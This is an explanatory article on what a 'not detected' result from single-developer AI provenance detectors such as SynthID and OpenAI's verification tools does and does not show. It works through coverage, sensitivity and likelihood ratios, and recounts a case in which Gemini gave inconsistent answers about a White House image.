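# Interpreting negative results from AI provenance detectors that recognize one developer's output

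## What a one-developer detector looks for and why it may find nothing

A provenance detector checks a file for signals from the system that made it. Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok's owner ByteDance each run a public one. Some of these tools look for a watermark, a machine-readable pattern that a developer builds into the pixels, sound or word choices of its AI's output. Some also read Content Credentials, signed metadata about a file's origin and edits that follows the C2PA industry standard. Most recognize only their own company's output, so a file made entirely by AI can still produce a negative result ("not detected").

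Suppose someone takes a screenshot of a picture made with ChatGPT and sends it to a friend. OpenAI puts both Content Credentials and a watermark in ChatGPT's images. The screenshot is a new file without the Content Credentials, but the watermark is in the pixels and may well survive. If it does, OpenAI's verification page can find it. The watermark check in Google's Gemini app won't find it, even though both companies use Google DeepMind's SynthID watermarking technology. As of late October 2026, the app's help page, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, stated that Gemini "can currently only recognize content created by Google AI tools." Gemini does read other companies' Content Credentials, so it might have identified the original file's origin. Google also has a separate public site, the SynthID Detector, which reads OpenAI's watermarks as well, according to Simons (2026), in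 *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*.

### How the signals go in and how a tool reads them

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes an image watermark that uses two neural networks. An encoder slightly changes the pixels of a finished image, and a decoder scores any image for the presence of the mark. Training penalizes the pair when the decoder misses a mark or finds one in an unmarked image, and a cap on the difference between the original and marked versions keeps the mark invisible. Training also applies random edits, such as compression and resizing, between the two networks, so the decoder trains on degraded images.

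Since the encoder works on finished images, it can mark the output of any model, and Google can supply it to other companies. The mark can carry a payload, a short string of bits, and Gowal and colleagues write that a shared service needs payloads to tell its customers apart. Payloads probably let a check accept Google's marks and ignore OpenAI's, though Google gives no technical reason on its help page.

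Someone has to decide how high the decoder's score must be before the tool reports "detected". Usually, they score a large set of unmarked images and set the threshold so that very few of them pass. The share that still passes is the false-positive rate, the chance that the tool reports a signal in content that never had one. A stricter threshold lowers this rate, but it also lowers the tool's sensitivity, the chance that it finds the signal in marked content in its condition when someone checks it. Some negative results therefore occur because the developer chose a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms.

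A third outcome, "uncertain", needs a second test. Gowal and colleagues compare a new image's score with stored scores from unmarked images and, separately, from marked ones. Suppose there are 999 stored scores of each kind, and the developer tolerates a 1% error rate for each test. The first test counts the unmarked images that score at least as high as the new one, adds one, and divides by 1,000. The second does the same with the marked images that score as low or lower.

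Suppose 2 unmarked images score at least as high as the new image, and 300 marked images score at least as low. The results are 0.3% and 30.1%. The new image would be very unusual among unmarked images but ordinary among marked ones, so the tool reports "detected". If the two counts were swapped, it would report "not detected". A badly degraded image might produce 3.1% and 2.5%. Neither figure is under 1%, so the tool can't rule out either explanation and can abstain.

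The Gemini app can return an unclear result. Google says this commonly happens because the image has too little detail to hold a watermark or because the AI edit was too small to leave a detectable one. OpenAI's interface for software developers returns only "detected" or "not detected" for SynthID, so a doubtful score must be reported as one or the other.

All of this depends on the stored examples resembling the files that people later upload. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several watermarks at an advertised false-positive rate of 1% and found that the actual rate could exceed 40% in the worst case. The version of SynthID for text that Google probably uses in practice failed on Python code with every secret key they tried. These findings also matter for negative results, because the obvious way to reduce false alarms is to require more evidence before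 reporting a mark, which makes a detector miss more marked files.

Text has no pixels to adjust, so it needs a different kind of watermark. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing at random among likely candidates. At each step, OpenAI's system, textGrain, prepares several adjusted versions of the model's probabilities, each favoring different tokens, and uses a secret key to select the version the model draws from. The versions average out to the original probabilities. A detector with the same key tests whether the favored tokens appear in a passage more often than expected by chance.

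Each token adds only a little evidence, so the watermark is hard to detect in short passages. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's own figures of about 80% detection for 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% for 400-token ones, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. A fairly modest edit, changing 25% of the words, lowers detection to 17%. Detection also varied in a test across the 24 official EU languages, where OpenAI detected 69.0% of passages in Spanish and 42.2% in Romanian before it strengthened the mark for the weaker languages. More than half of the watermarked Romanian passages therefore came back negative.

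Content Credentials rely on a cryptographic signature, not a score. The tool that makes or edits a file attaches a manifest, a block of metadata that can name the issuer, the model, the time and the actions taken, and the issuer signs it. Software that reads the file checks the signature, and the check fails if the file was changed without a proper update to the manifest. OpenAI's guide for software developers, *Content provenance*, classifies a file's manifest as trusted, valid, invalid or not present. The outcome is "detected" only if a trusted or valid manifest names OpenAI as its issuer and records an AI generation step. An image with intact credentials from another AI company therefore returns "not detected". The issuer field in the same response may still name that company, so anyone who reads only the outcome can miss direct evidence of AI.

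### What OpenAI's checks cover

OpenAI's coverage differs a good deal by medium. As of early December 2026 it looked like this:

| Medium | Signal | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Content Credentials and SynthID watermark | Anyone |
| Audio | SynthID watermark | Anyone |
| PDFs | Content Credentials, on exports from supported OpenAI tools | Anyone |
| Text | textGrain watermark, for ChatGPT users in the EU and for API customers anywhere who switch it on | Approved institutions only |
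| Video | None; OpenAI has discontinued Sora, its video generator | No check on offer |

The OpenAI verification page accepts the first three, but not text, and looks only for OpenAI's own signals. OpenAI marks text because the EU AI Act requires providers to make generated text machine-identifiable, and it does not offer the text detector publicly, citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Research, academic and similar institutions can apply for access, and OpenAI decides case by case. An approved researcher who checks an essay written with ChatGPT in Canada should still expect a negative result, since OpenAI does not mark ChatGPT's text outside the EU by default.

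### The histories behind a negative result

In the simplest case, the detector finds nothing because no AI was involved. Someone took a photograph or wrote a paragraph, so it never carried a signal.

Another developer's AI may have made the file. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) surveyed the public detectors over the summer and noted that Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, and that ByteDance's detector covers only output from ByteDance's own apps. OpenAI's tools are not designed to find either company's output. If a model's makers add no mark, no detector of this kind can find anything in its output.

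The file may also come from the developer the detector covers, but through a service or model that doesn't mark its output. OpenAI's API marks its output except for models that the company is about to retire, including gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, whether output from OpenAI models is marked varies by model and medium. Someone who receives the picture can't easily find out which service or model produced it.

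A file's age can also explain a negative result. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company began attaching Content Credentials to images in 2024, added SynthID watermarks to images in May 2026 and extended them to audio that July. A picture that ChatGPT made in 2025 therefore had metadata but no SynthID watermark. A screenshot of that picture has neither, so OpenAI's page will find nothing in it, although the page may well recognize a screenshot of a ChatGPT picture from this autumn.

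A detector's coverage is the share of AI-made content, among the files being checked, that was given a signal the tool can read. Coverage falls when those files include content from other developers' models, content made before the developer began adding the signal, or content made through a route that doesn't add it. Better decoding cannot fix any of these gaps.

Ordinary handling can remove a signal that was once there. Metadata is the more fragile kind, and a screenshot, a file conversion or an upload to a site that strips it is enough to remove it. Watermarks in images hold up much better. Gowal and colleagues put 10,000 marked photographs through 30 common edits, using the SynthID variant that Google offers to partners and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The decoder found 99.98% of the marks after edits of random strength and 98.06% after the harshest combinations of edits.

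Results outside the laboratory are more mixed. EBU saw Google's detector miss a Google image that someone had photographed off a screen, and cited a Reuters analysis in which Meta's tool failed on some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal. These isolated failures are little evidence of how often detection fails. But Google chose the edits for its own test, and a picture that has passed through several phones and platforms may have been altered more heavily. Audio clips can also be too short to check.

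People also remove marks on purpose, and a negative result cannot distinguish that from an accident.

### Three questions that a check can confuse

Google's help page lists three questions a user might ask Gemini about an upload: whether Google's AI created or edited it, whether it is AI-generated, and whether it is a real video. The SynthID check in the app directly addresses only the first.

A one-developer detector checks whether that developer's tools made a file, so a negative result doesn't rule out another developer's AI. For example, if you upload an image from Muse Image, Meta's image generator, to OpenAI's detector, the result is "not detected". That result is correct because OpenAI had no part in the image, even though AI made it.

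Even knowing for certain whether AI was used may not help establish authenticity, which is whether the file shows what people say it shows. Suppose someone posts a news photographer's 2019 picture of a flooded street as a picture of last night's storm. No AI was used, so every provenance detector could correctly return a negative result, and the post would still be false. Conversely, if a picture editor uses ChatGPT to remove a speck of dust from a truthful photograph, the new file can carry OpenAI's signals. OpenAI warns that a signal does not show how much of the content its tools generated or edited, or that the picture has been presented in the correct context. For the flooded street, the useful evidence is the date and place of the original photograph, which a reverse image search might find.

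## How much a negative result tells you

Suppose you upload a picture from a friend to OpenAI's verification page and the result is "not detected". How much this should lower your suspicion that AI made the picture depends on how often AI-made pictures get this result and how often other pictures do. If 73 of every 100 AI-made pictures come back negative, along with almost every ordinary photograph, the result should lower your suspicion only a little.

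The likelihood ratio expresses this comparison as a number. It is the probability of a result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Here it is about 0.73. A ratio of 1 means the result is equally likely under both hypotheses, so it favors neither. The closer the ratio is to 0, the more strongly the result counts against the first hypothesis.

The ratio works on odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 50% chance is odds of 1, a 90% chance is odds of 9, and a 10% chance is odds of 1/9. Your odds before the test are the prior odds, your odds after it are the posterior odds, and Bayes' theorem connects them:

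posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so posterior odds of 0.73 correspond to a probability of 0.73/1.73, or 42%.

The prior probability that a file came from AI can matter more than the test. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines a detector that is right 95% of the time on both human and AI essays. If 1% of a class's essays come from AI, a flagged essay has only a 16% chance of being one of them. If half do, the chance is 95%. Negative results depend on the prior in the same way. OpenAI advises people who get one to consider the file's source and context, which amounts to estimating the prior. A "not detected" result on a cousin's holiday photo therefore leaves less reason for doubt than the same result on a picture of a minister taking a bribe, posted by a week-old account.

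### A formula for each question

Three quantities determine the ratio: coverage (c), the tool's sensitivity (s) and its false-positive rate (f).

Take the developer question, and assume for now that the developer marks everything its tools make. If those tools made the file, the result is negative only when the detector misses the signal, which has probability 1 − s. If they didn't make it, the result is negative unless there is a false alarm, so the probability is 1 − f. The likelihood ratio for the developer question is therefore

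(1 − s) / (1 − f)

For the AI question there are two ways for an AI-made file to come back negative. It may have a readable signal that the detector misses, with probability c(1 − s). Or it may never have had one, and the detector correctly finds nothing, with probability (1 − c)(1 − f). A file made without AI comes back negative with probability 1 − f, as before. Adding the two AI routes together and dividing by 1 − f gives

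1 − c + c(1 − s) / (1 − f)

When false positives are rare, the ratio is very close to 1 − cs. The product cs is the share of AI-made files in the pile that the tool would flag, so the ratio is roughly the share it would miss. The ratio can never drop below 1 − c, however good the detector is.

People who build text watermarks also separate the two questions. In *Watermarking*, Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) test the hypothesis that a text contains the provider's mark against the hypothesis that it doesn't. The second hypothesis covers all unmarked text, whether a person or a model wrote it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says the company's key can only help estimate how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text.

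### A worked example

The inputs here are illustrative. Suppose c is 0.3, s is 0.9 and f is 0.001.

For the developer question, the ratio is 0.1/0.999, or about 0.10. If you thought there was a 50% chance that the developer's tools made the file, a negative result lowers that chance to about 9%. This is a large drop, so a negative result is good evidence on this question.

For the question of whether the file is AI-made, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.10, or about 0.73. A negative result therefore lowers a 50% prior only to 42%, a 90% prior to 87%, and a 10% prior to 7.5%.

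With a 50% prior and 30% coverage, there is initially a 15% chance that the file is AI-made and has a readable signal, a 35% chance that it is AI-made without one, and a 50% chance that no AI was involved. After a negative result, these become 1.7%, 40.5% and 57.8%. The check has almost ruled out marked AI but made unmarked AI more likely, so if you were worried about an unmarked model all along, "not detected" should worry you slightly more.

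Each cell in the table gives the probability that the file is AI-made after a negative result, with s fixed at 0.9 and f at 0.001. The table shows how much this probability depends on coverage.

| Coverage | Likelihood ratio | 10% prior | 50% prior | 90% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 9.6% | 48.8% | 89.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 7.5% | 42.2% | 86.8% |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 4.9% | 31.5% | 80.5% |
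| 0.9 | 0.19 | 2.1% | 16.0% | 63.1% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.1% | 9.1% | 47.4% |

In the bottom row, every AI-made file got a signal, so the AI question has the same ratio as the developer question. Even there, someone who was 90% sure that AI made the file would be about 50% sure after a negative result.

A better decoder helps much less than wider coverage. With coverage at 0.3, a negative result from the imperfect detector lowers a 50% prior to 42%, and one from a detector that never missed a signal would lower it to 41%. With coverage doubled to 0.6, a negative result from the imperfect detector lowers the same prior to about 32%.

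Using more than one tool can provide some of that extra coverage. If two detectors each cover a different 30% of the AI-made files, negative results from both have the same effect as one negative result from a detector that covers 60%. Checking a file twice with the same tool adds nothing, because the second check looks for the same signal in the same pixels.

The developer formula needs an adjustment because real companies don't mark everything. OpenAI, for example, leaves output from a few older image models unmarked. You can reuse the AI formula, with c as the share of the developer's own output that got a signal. If a developer marks 90% of its output and s is 0.9, the ratio for the developer question is about 0.19, nearly double the earlier 0.10.

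### When deceivers choose the generator

Coverage depends on which files you are checking, and the files that reach a fact-checker are not a random sample of AI output. Most people who make pictures with ChatGPT have no reason to hide it, but someone who wants to pass off a fake as a news photograph does. The easiest way to avoid OpenAI's watermark is to use a generator that doesn't add one.

So coverage among suspect files may be far lower than coverage among AI images in general. If it is 0.05, again an illustrative figure, and s and f are as before, the ratio is about 0.96 and a 50% prior falls only to 49%. The check is then almost useless, although the same tool and decoder were modestly useful on ordinary files.

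Deceivers can also lower sensitivity by cropping, compressing or deliberately attacking a marked file. If that cuts s from 0.9 to 0.5 among suspect files, the 0.96 rises to 0.98. This effect is small because coverage is already so low that few of these files have marks.

Selection can also work in the other direction. A teacher in Madrid might have students who all write with ChatGPT through a school account, so that nearly every AI-written essay carries OpenAI's text watermark. If c is 0.95 and s is 0.9, the ratio for the AI question is about 0.15, and a 50% prior falls to 13%. The teacher would need to know a lot about the students' habits to justify that figure, and even one student using a different chatbot would weaken it.

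Treating negative results as reassurance probably also lowers coverage among files made to deceive, where coverage matters most. The more people are reassured by a negative result, the more a deceiver gains by arranging for one.

### Working with OpenAI's text rates

OpenAI has published some sensitivities for text, so the second example needs fewer invented numbers. To compare languages, the company generated 500 synthetic English prompts on varied topics and translated them into the other 23 official EU languages. It then measured how often its detector found the watermark at a 1% false-positive rate. Spanish had the highest detection rate, 69.0%, and Romanian the lowest, 42.2%.

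If you think there is a 50% chance that a Spanish passage carries OpenAI's mark, a negative result lowers that chance to 24%, because its likelihood ratio is 0.31/0.99, or about 0.31. For a Romanian passage, the ratio is 0.578/0.99, or about 0.58, and the chance falls only to 37%.

These are baseline rates, measured before OpenAI strengthened the watermark for languages where detection was below 60%, so the Romanian figure understates what the stronger setting can do. If the change raised Romanian detection to 60%, a negative result would lower the 50% prior to 29%.

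The table adds the other rates OpenAI published in October, as reported by Rijo, all at a target false-positive rate of 1%. The last column is for the AI question and still uses an illustrative coverage of 0.3. Both right-hand columns start from a 50% prior.

| Text | Sensitivity | Chance it carries OpenAI's mark, after a negative | Chance it is AI-written, after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 400 tokens | about 95% | 5% | 42% |
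| Psychology, 200 tokens | about 80% | 17% | 43% |
| Spanish, baseline | 69.0% | 24% | 44% |
| Romanian, baseline | 42.2% | 37% | 47% |
| After 25% of the words change | 17% | 46% | 49% |

The third column ranges from 5% to 46%, so how much a negative result tells you about the developer question depends heavily on the passage. The last column barely changes because, at 30% coverage, the unmarked 70% dominates however well the detector performs.

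Coverage for text may well be below 0.3. Most Spanish speakers live in Latin America, where OpenAI doesn't mark ChatGPT's text by default, so the 69.0% rate for Spanish generally doesn't apply to their essays. The Romanian rate generally doesn't apply to essays from Moldova either. Spanish, the best-performing language in OpenAI's test, could therefore have lower coverage than a language spoken mostly inside the EU.

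How much a negative result tells you also depends on the kind of text. OpenAI notes that the EU's code of practice doesn't require a watermark in code snippets or in outputs under 200 tokens, about 150 English words. When the model answers a math problem or copies a passage on request, it has few choices of words, so the watermark may be too faint to detect. Whether you treat such a text as unmarked (lower c) or as marked but undetectable (lower s) hardly matters for the AI question, because only the product of c and s affects the answer.

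Why does a modest edit do so much damage? Delbianco and colleagues work it out for watermarks like SynthID's text version, in which a secret key and the last few tokens, generally four, decide which next token to favor. When an editor replaces one token, the detector loses the evidence at that position. It also loses the evidence at the next four, because they depended on the replaced token. If the editor replaces a random share d of the tokens, the share of positions that survive is

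(1 − d)⁵

At d = 0.25 that is about 24%. The detector can't identify which positions survived, so it averages them with the ruined ones, and the average signal per token drops to 24% of its original strength. The length of text needed for a given level of certainty grows with the inverse square of the signal, so the edited passage would have to be about 18 times as long, or about three times as long if only 10% of tokens were replaced. OpenAI's textGrain is a different scheme and its numbers will differ, but a fall to 17% after a quarter of the words change is the kind of collapse this arithmetic predicts.

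Heavy editing also makes the hypothesis less clear. *VOW* (2026), which proposes a way for outsiders to re-check a watermark detector's result, correctly warns that a negative result after substantial rewriting is weak evidence about whether the original text was watermarked. But after that much rewriting, it may be unclear whether the original still matters. Anthropic points out that if someone has replaced every word of a text that Claude wrote, it is arguable whether the text is still AI-generated.

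### When finding nothing is evidence of absence

If finding a watermark would raise the probability that OpenAI's tools made a file, then looking and not finding one must lower it, at least slightly. The popular slogan that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence is therefore false, taken literally, in most cases of interest. How much a negative result lowers the probability depends on how likely the search was to find a watermark if OpenAI's tools had made the file.

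A negative result from a detector with low coverage is only weak evidence that a file is not AI-generated, just as a missing fossil is only weak evidence against shared ancestry. If two living species share an ancestor, animals with a form somewhere between them probably once existed, and a fossil of one would be strong evidence for the shared ancestor. But very few animals leave fossils, and people have dug up only some of those, so biologists would quite likely have no such fossil even if the ancestor was real. If a generator adds no marks to its files, the detector has no chance of recognizing them.

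Philosophers have long classed arguments of the form "nobody has found X, so there is no X" as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. The cognitive scientists Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, treat the textbook examples as weak arguments that have the same structure as good ones. "This drug is safe, because trials have found no side effects" can be a strong argument if the trials were large and careful, but "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is a weak one. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, attribute the weakness of the ghost argument to the low sensitivity of any test for ghosts and a low prior belief in them.

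They also describe a property, epistemic closure, that is close to what coverage means for a detector. A record is closed if it would contain the fact in question were the fact true. Railway timetables list every stop, so if one doesn't list Hatfield among a train's stops, you can conclude that the train doesn't stop there. Closure can be partial. Suppose you ask the organizer of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and the organizer replies that Smith hasn't said he isn't. You can be fairly confident that he'll be there if everyone else has replied, but you have learned almost nothing if nobody has.

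A negative result from a detector that recognizes only one developer's output is good evidence that the developer's AI did not produce the content, but poor evidence that no AI did.

In their first experiment, Hahn and colleagues gave 73 people short dialogues in which one speaker offered evidence to another, then asked how convinced the listener should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Evidence from a reliable source scored 5.58 on average, and evidence from an unreliable one scored 3.21. The difference between positive and negative claims was much smaller, with averages of 4.53 and 4.27, so participants didn't reject negative arguments wholesale. However, they were university students and staff judging written dialogues, which is quite different from glancing at a detector's output on a phone.

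The same work gives a reason to expect that a positive result will usually tell you more than a negative one. With a 50% prior and a test that is better than chance, positive results are more trustworthy than negative ones whenever the test is less likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a real case. Provenance detectors fit this description very well when the question is whether a file is AI-made. With the illustrative inputs from before, a detection raises the probability that the file is AI-made from 50% to 99.6%, while a negative result leaves you only 58% confident that it isn't.

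Failing to find evidence for a claim also differs from finding evidence against it. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, distinguish between a search that finds evidence for a claim, one that finds evidence against it, and one that finds nothing on the subject. For a photograph, evidence against AI generation might be Content Credentials from the camera that took it, whereas "not detected" is a case of finding nothing. Finding nothing is informative only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other.

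Their experiment shows how an omission can be evidence. Students read a university application from an imaginary James, who wanted to study mathematics, with a reference that said only that he was punctual and dressed smartly. When the reference came from his maths teacher, the students rated James lower, since a maths teacher would have mentioned any mathematical ability. When the same words came from a tutor who met James once a term, the ratings didn't reliably change, since the tutor wouldn't have known. A detector that recognizes one developer's output is like the teacher when the question is whether that developer's model produced the content, so a negative result is evidence that it didn't. When the question is whether any AI produced it, the detector is mostly like the tutor, because it isn't built to recognize other developers' output.

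Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, doubts that probability is the right tool here. He objects that scientists who study the distant past reason from missing evidence even when they never had much chance of finding it, and he thinks this is justified because it prompts people to investigate related hypotheses. This is a good objection to the rule that absence counts only when you strongly expected to find something. It is a weaker objection to the likelihood ratio, which allows weak expectations to produce weak evidence. But Brewer's point is useful for someone with a suspicious file, because a negative result that barely changes the odds can still suggest what to do next, such as asking the sender for the original file, whose metadata may be intact.

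### Published and unpublished inputs

Developers publish more about sensitivity than about the other two quantities in the formulas. The text rates above come from OpenAI. For images, SynthID's sensitivity was 98.06% in Google's harshest test. At that rate, a negative result lowers a 50% prior on the developer question to about 2%.

These are laboratory figures, though, and the formula needs the sensitivity for the particular file you are checking. That depends on details nobody can look up, such as how many times a picture has passed through a messaging app or how heavily someone cropped it. Outsiders also have difficulty checking what companies run in practice. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that the evidence for text watermarks comes from tests on models that anyone can download, while nobody outside the company can inspect the configuration it has deployed.

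Dao and colleagues point out that an advertised false-positive rate of 1% is often an average over all the secret keys a company might have drawn. The company uses only one key, so its own rate may be different. Suppose a detector flagged no human writing with 90% of keys and a tenth of it with the other 10%. The average would be 1%, but a company with one of the worse keys would have a false-positive rate of 10%. In Dao and colleagues' own reimplementation of textGrain, the average stayed near 1%, but some keys had rates well above that.

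This matters little for negative results. If f in the worked example were 0.4, close to the worst case Dao and colleagues found, instead of 0.001, the ratio for the AI question would go from 0.73 to 0.75. A positive result would lose nearly all its value, since its ratio would drop from about 270 to about 1.4. The more important effect on negative results is indirect, through the much stricter threshold that Dao and colleagues recommend. For a 1% target, their method could mean flagging a text only when its score would occur by chance about once in 40,000 times. They found that this reduces the sensitivity of most watermarks only a little.

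Coverage, the share of AI-made content that carries the developer's mark, is the most important input for judging whether something was made by AI, but developers don't publish it. OpenAI lists the products, models and file types it marks, but to calculate coverage you would also need to know how much of the AI-made content you are checking comes from everyone else, including people running unmarked models on their own computers. OpenAI can count only its own output. Even a good estimate for the whole internet, if somebody measured one, would not be the figure for the suspect pictures in one newsroom's inbox.

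If you know only that coverage is between 0.05 and 0.6, then with the other illustrative inputs the ratio is between 0.96 and 0.46, and a 50% prior falls to between 49% and 32%. If you know nothing about coverage, a 50% prior could stay at 50% or fall as low as 9%.

Even if you are uncertain about coverage, you can still reach a single answer for one file. The ratio changes linearly with c, so using your average guess for c gives the same result as working through every possibility. Someone who thinks 0.05 and 0.55 are equally likely can use 0.3 and arrive at 42%. This is a correct guide to one person's belief about one file.

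However, the 42% then depends on a guess that another careful person could reasonably make differently, and a tool that displayed it would present the guess as a measurement. The errors also don't cancel out across pictures. If a newsroom checks 500 pictures and the true coverage in its pile is 0.05, the estimate is too low for every negative result that started from the same prior, and checking another 500 won't correct it.

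## The view that a negative result rules out the developer's own tools

As of late October 2026, Google's help page for the Gemini app stated that finding no SynthID watermark "means the image or video wasn't created or edited by Google AI", but that another company's AI could have made it. OpenAI uses the same watermarking technology but does not conclude that a negative result rules out its own tools.

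Google is right to add that other AI systems could be responsible, because whether Google's AI was used is a separate question from whether any AI was used. The disputed part is the flat statement about Google's own AI. An older Google DeepMind page was more cautious. It described a check with three confidence levels, in which a detected watermark meant only that Imagen, Google's image generator, had "likely" made part of the picture.

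### The case for a flat answer

Google decides whether its own images get a mark. Gowal and colleagues report that SynthID-Image marks all of Google's AI-generated imagery. By May 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, more than 100 billion images and videos had been marked. If nearly all of Google's output is marked, a Google image will rarely come back negative unless the decoder misses the mark.

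In Google's tests, the decoder still found 99.72% of the marks across all the edits at their most severe settings. On the harshest combinations of edits, it found about 98%, while the best of seven rival watermarks was detected 56% of the time. If the 99.72% rate is accurate, someone who was 90% sure that Google's AI made a picture should be about 2.5% sure after a negative result. That is much stronger evidence than people usually need to say that one thing "means" another.

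The paper's treatment of uncertain results strengthens the case. If the developer tolerates a 1% error rate in the two-test procedure, at most 1% of marked images get a "not detected", provided that they resemble the stored examples. That limit rises to 2% when the stored set includes several edited versions of each image, though Gowal and colleagues never saw the error rise in practice. A negative result is therefore more reliable from a tool that can abstain than from one that must choose between two answers. The Gemini app has an "isn't clear" answer, although Google doesn't specify how the app decides to give it.

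A clear answer to a narrow question is also useful. Suppose a reporter is deciding whether to pursue a rumor that a campaign made its latest picture with Gemini. "We found no watermark, which may or may not mean something" doesn't help much. If the detector really misses only one in several hundred Gemini pictures, that hedge is arguably more misleading than saying flatly that Gemini didn't make the picture.

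### Exceptions on the same page

Further down the same page, Google writes that the watermark will "usually" survive rescaling, recoloring and compression, but that the tool may fail to detect it after many alterations. As written, this contradicts the page's earlier statement. If a Google image has been altered so much that the app finds no watermark, a user who follows the help page will wrongly conclude that Google's AI had no part in it. Google also tells users to crop screenshots tightly and not to upload collages, so the result can depend on how someone prepares the file.

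The page also lists very simple images and very small AI edits as common reasons for an unclear result. Someone defending the wording could reply that such files get "isn't clear" and so never get a flat negative. This defense may well hold for simple images. Gowal and colleagues note that a developer can choose not to mark nearly uniform images, and that basic statistics are enough to identify them. The app could run the same statistics on an upload and abstain if the image is nearly uniform.

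Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) gives an example of a small edit, changing the color of a small flower in the background of a photo. If such an edit leaves no detectable mark, the decoder can't distinguish the photo from an unedited one. To abstain on it, the app would have to abstain on nearly every real photograph. The app therefore presumably reports that some of these photos weren't "created or edited by Google AI", which is false.

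The same announcement shows that age matters for Google's files too. Google Photos began marking edits made with Reimagine, a generative editing feature, in February 2025, so a picture edited with Reimagine that January probably contains no mark to detect.

Some people also try to remove the watermark deliberately. EBU Spotlight notes that internet users have made tools that supposedly remove SynthID watermarks. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aimed instead to make attacks require a lot of resources. One kind of attack uses another AI model to redraw the picture, which can remove the watermark. They report making the watermark robust to weak, off-the-shelf versions of this attack, but stronger versions may still remove it.

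Google's flat wording does the most harm when someone strips the mark from a Gemini image. The forger would escape detection even if the wording were cautious, but Google's wording also lets them cite a statement from Google that its AI didn't make the picture.

### The sensitivity the claim would need

Taken literally, the help page requires Google to mark every file its AI touches and the detector never to miss a mark. No watermark meets that standard, so a fairer test is whether a negative result leaves at most a 1% chance that Google's AI was involved. By the ratio for the developer question, the sensitivity this takes depends on the prior:

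| Chance of Google AI before the check | Sensitivity needed to leave at most 1% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 99.9% |

These figures assume that Google marks every image its tools generate. If it left 2% of them unmarked, a negative result from even a perfect decoder would leave about a 2% chance that the image came from Google, given a 50% prior.

Google has published nothing that shows whether the Gemini app meets these requirements. The closest figures, from Gowal and colleagues, easily meet the 91% requirement and meet the 99% requirement except on the harshest combinations of edits. They meet the 99.9% requirement on edits of random strength (99.98%) but not on the most severe ones.

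However, those rates are for the partner variant, and neither the paper nor the help page gives a rate for the version in Google's own products. The test images were also all photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. Gowal and colleagues warn that logos, pixel art and sparse drawings are harder to watermark and rarely appear in such collections, but people often ask image generators for logos and drawings.

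Gemini's task is also harder than the headline test, because it must distinguish Google's marks from those of other SynthID users. If it does this by reading the payload, a less prominent result applies. When Gowal and colleagues detected marks by matching payload bits, the detection rate on the harshest combinations fell from about 98% to about 92%. At 92%, a negative result lowers a 50% prior to about 7%, which is good evidence but not enough to justify saying "wasn't". Gemini may combine the two signals in some better way.

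Independent testing gives some reason for doubt. The news site Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined thirteen companies, including Google, for *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* (Indicator, August 2026). Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that correctly identified every image from the company's own AI tool. A single miss was enough to fail, so this result doesn't measure sensitivity. But if the misses came back as plain negatives, Google's wording would have been false at least once for five of the six companies.

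A small error rate can also produce many false negatives when a detector is widely used. PPC Land reports that people had used verification in the Gemini app 50 million times by May 2026. If, for illustration, a tenth of those checks were on Google's own output and the app missed 0.28% of them, the rate in the severe-edit test, it would have returned 14,000 false negatives.

The argument that the developer controls marking gets weaker as a detector covers more developers. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, the separate SynthID Detector recognizes content from NVIDIA and Kakao as well as OpenAI, with Apple to follow. Simons reported that Google opened it to everyone on October 7, 2026. If Google used the help page's wording there, it would be vouching for other companies' marking practices, including OpenAI's, which have gaps. On the same page, DeepMind promises less about the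 checks in Gemini, Search and Chrome, saying that each will look for a watermark and "let you know if it finds one."

### What went wrong in use

In January 2026 the official White House account on X posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted the same scene, with Levy Armstrong looking composed. *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* describes how reporters at The Intercept uploaded the White House picture, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version to Gemini and asked about SynthID. Gemini answered that Google's AI had likely generated or modified all or part of the White House picture and its copy, and that Noem's appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story based on this answer.

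A Google spokesperson then told the reporters that the company couldn't reproduce the result and asked them to try again. This time Gemini's answer didn't mention SynthID, although they had asked for it by name. The answer called the White House picture "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as stoic, which fits Noem's picture but not the one they had asked about. When they asked again less than an hour later, Gemini's answer cited a SynthID analysis and stated that Google's AI had not made the image, but that the tool couldn't tell whether other AI products had.

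Google never explained the discrepancy. Its spokesperson kept asking for the exact wording of the original prompt, which the reporters hadn't saved, and finally wrote, "Sorry, don't have anything for you." The White House replied, "The memes will continue," and didn't dispute that someone had doctored the picture.

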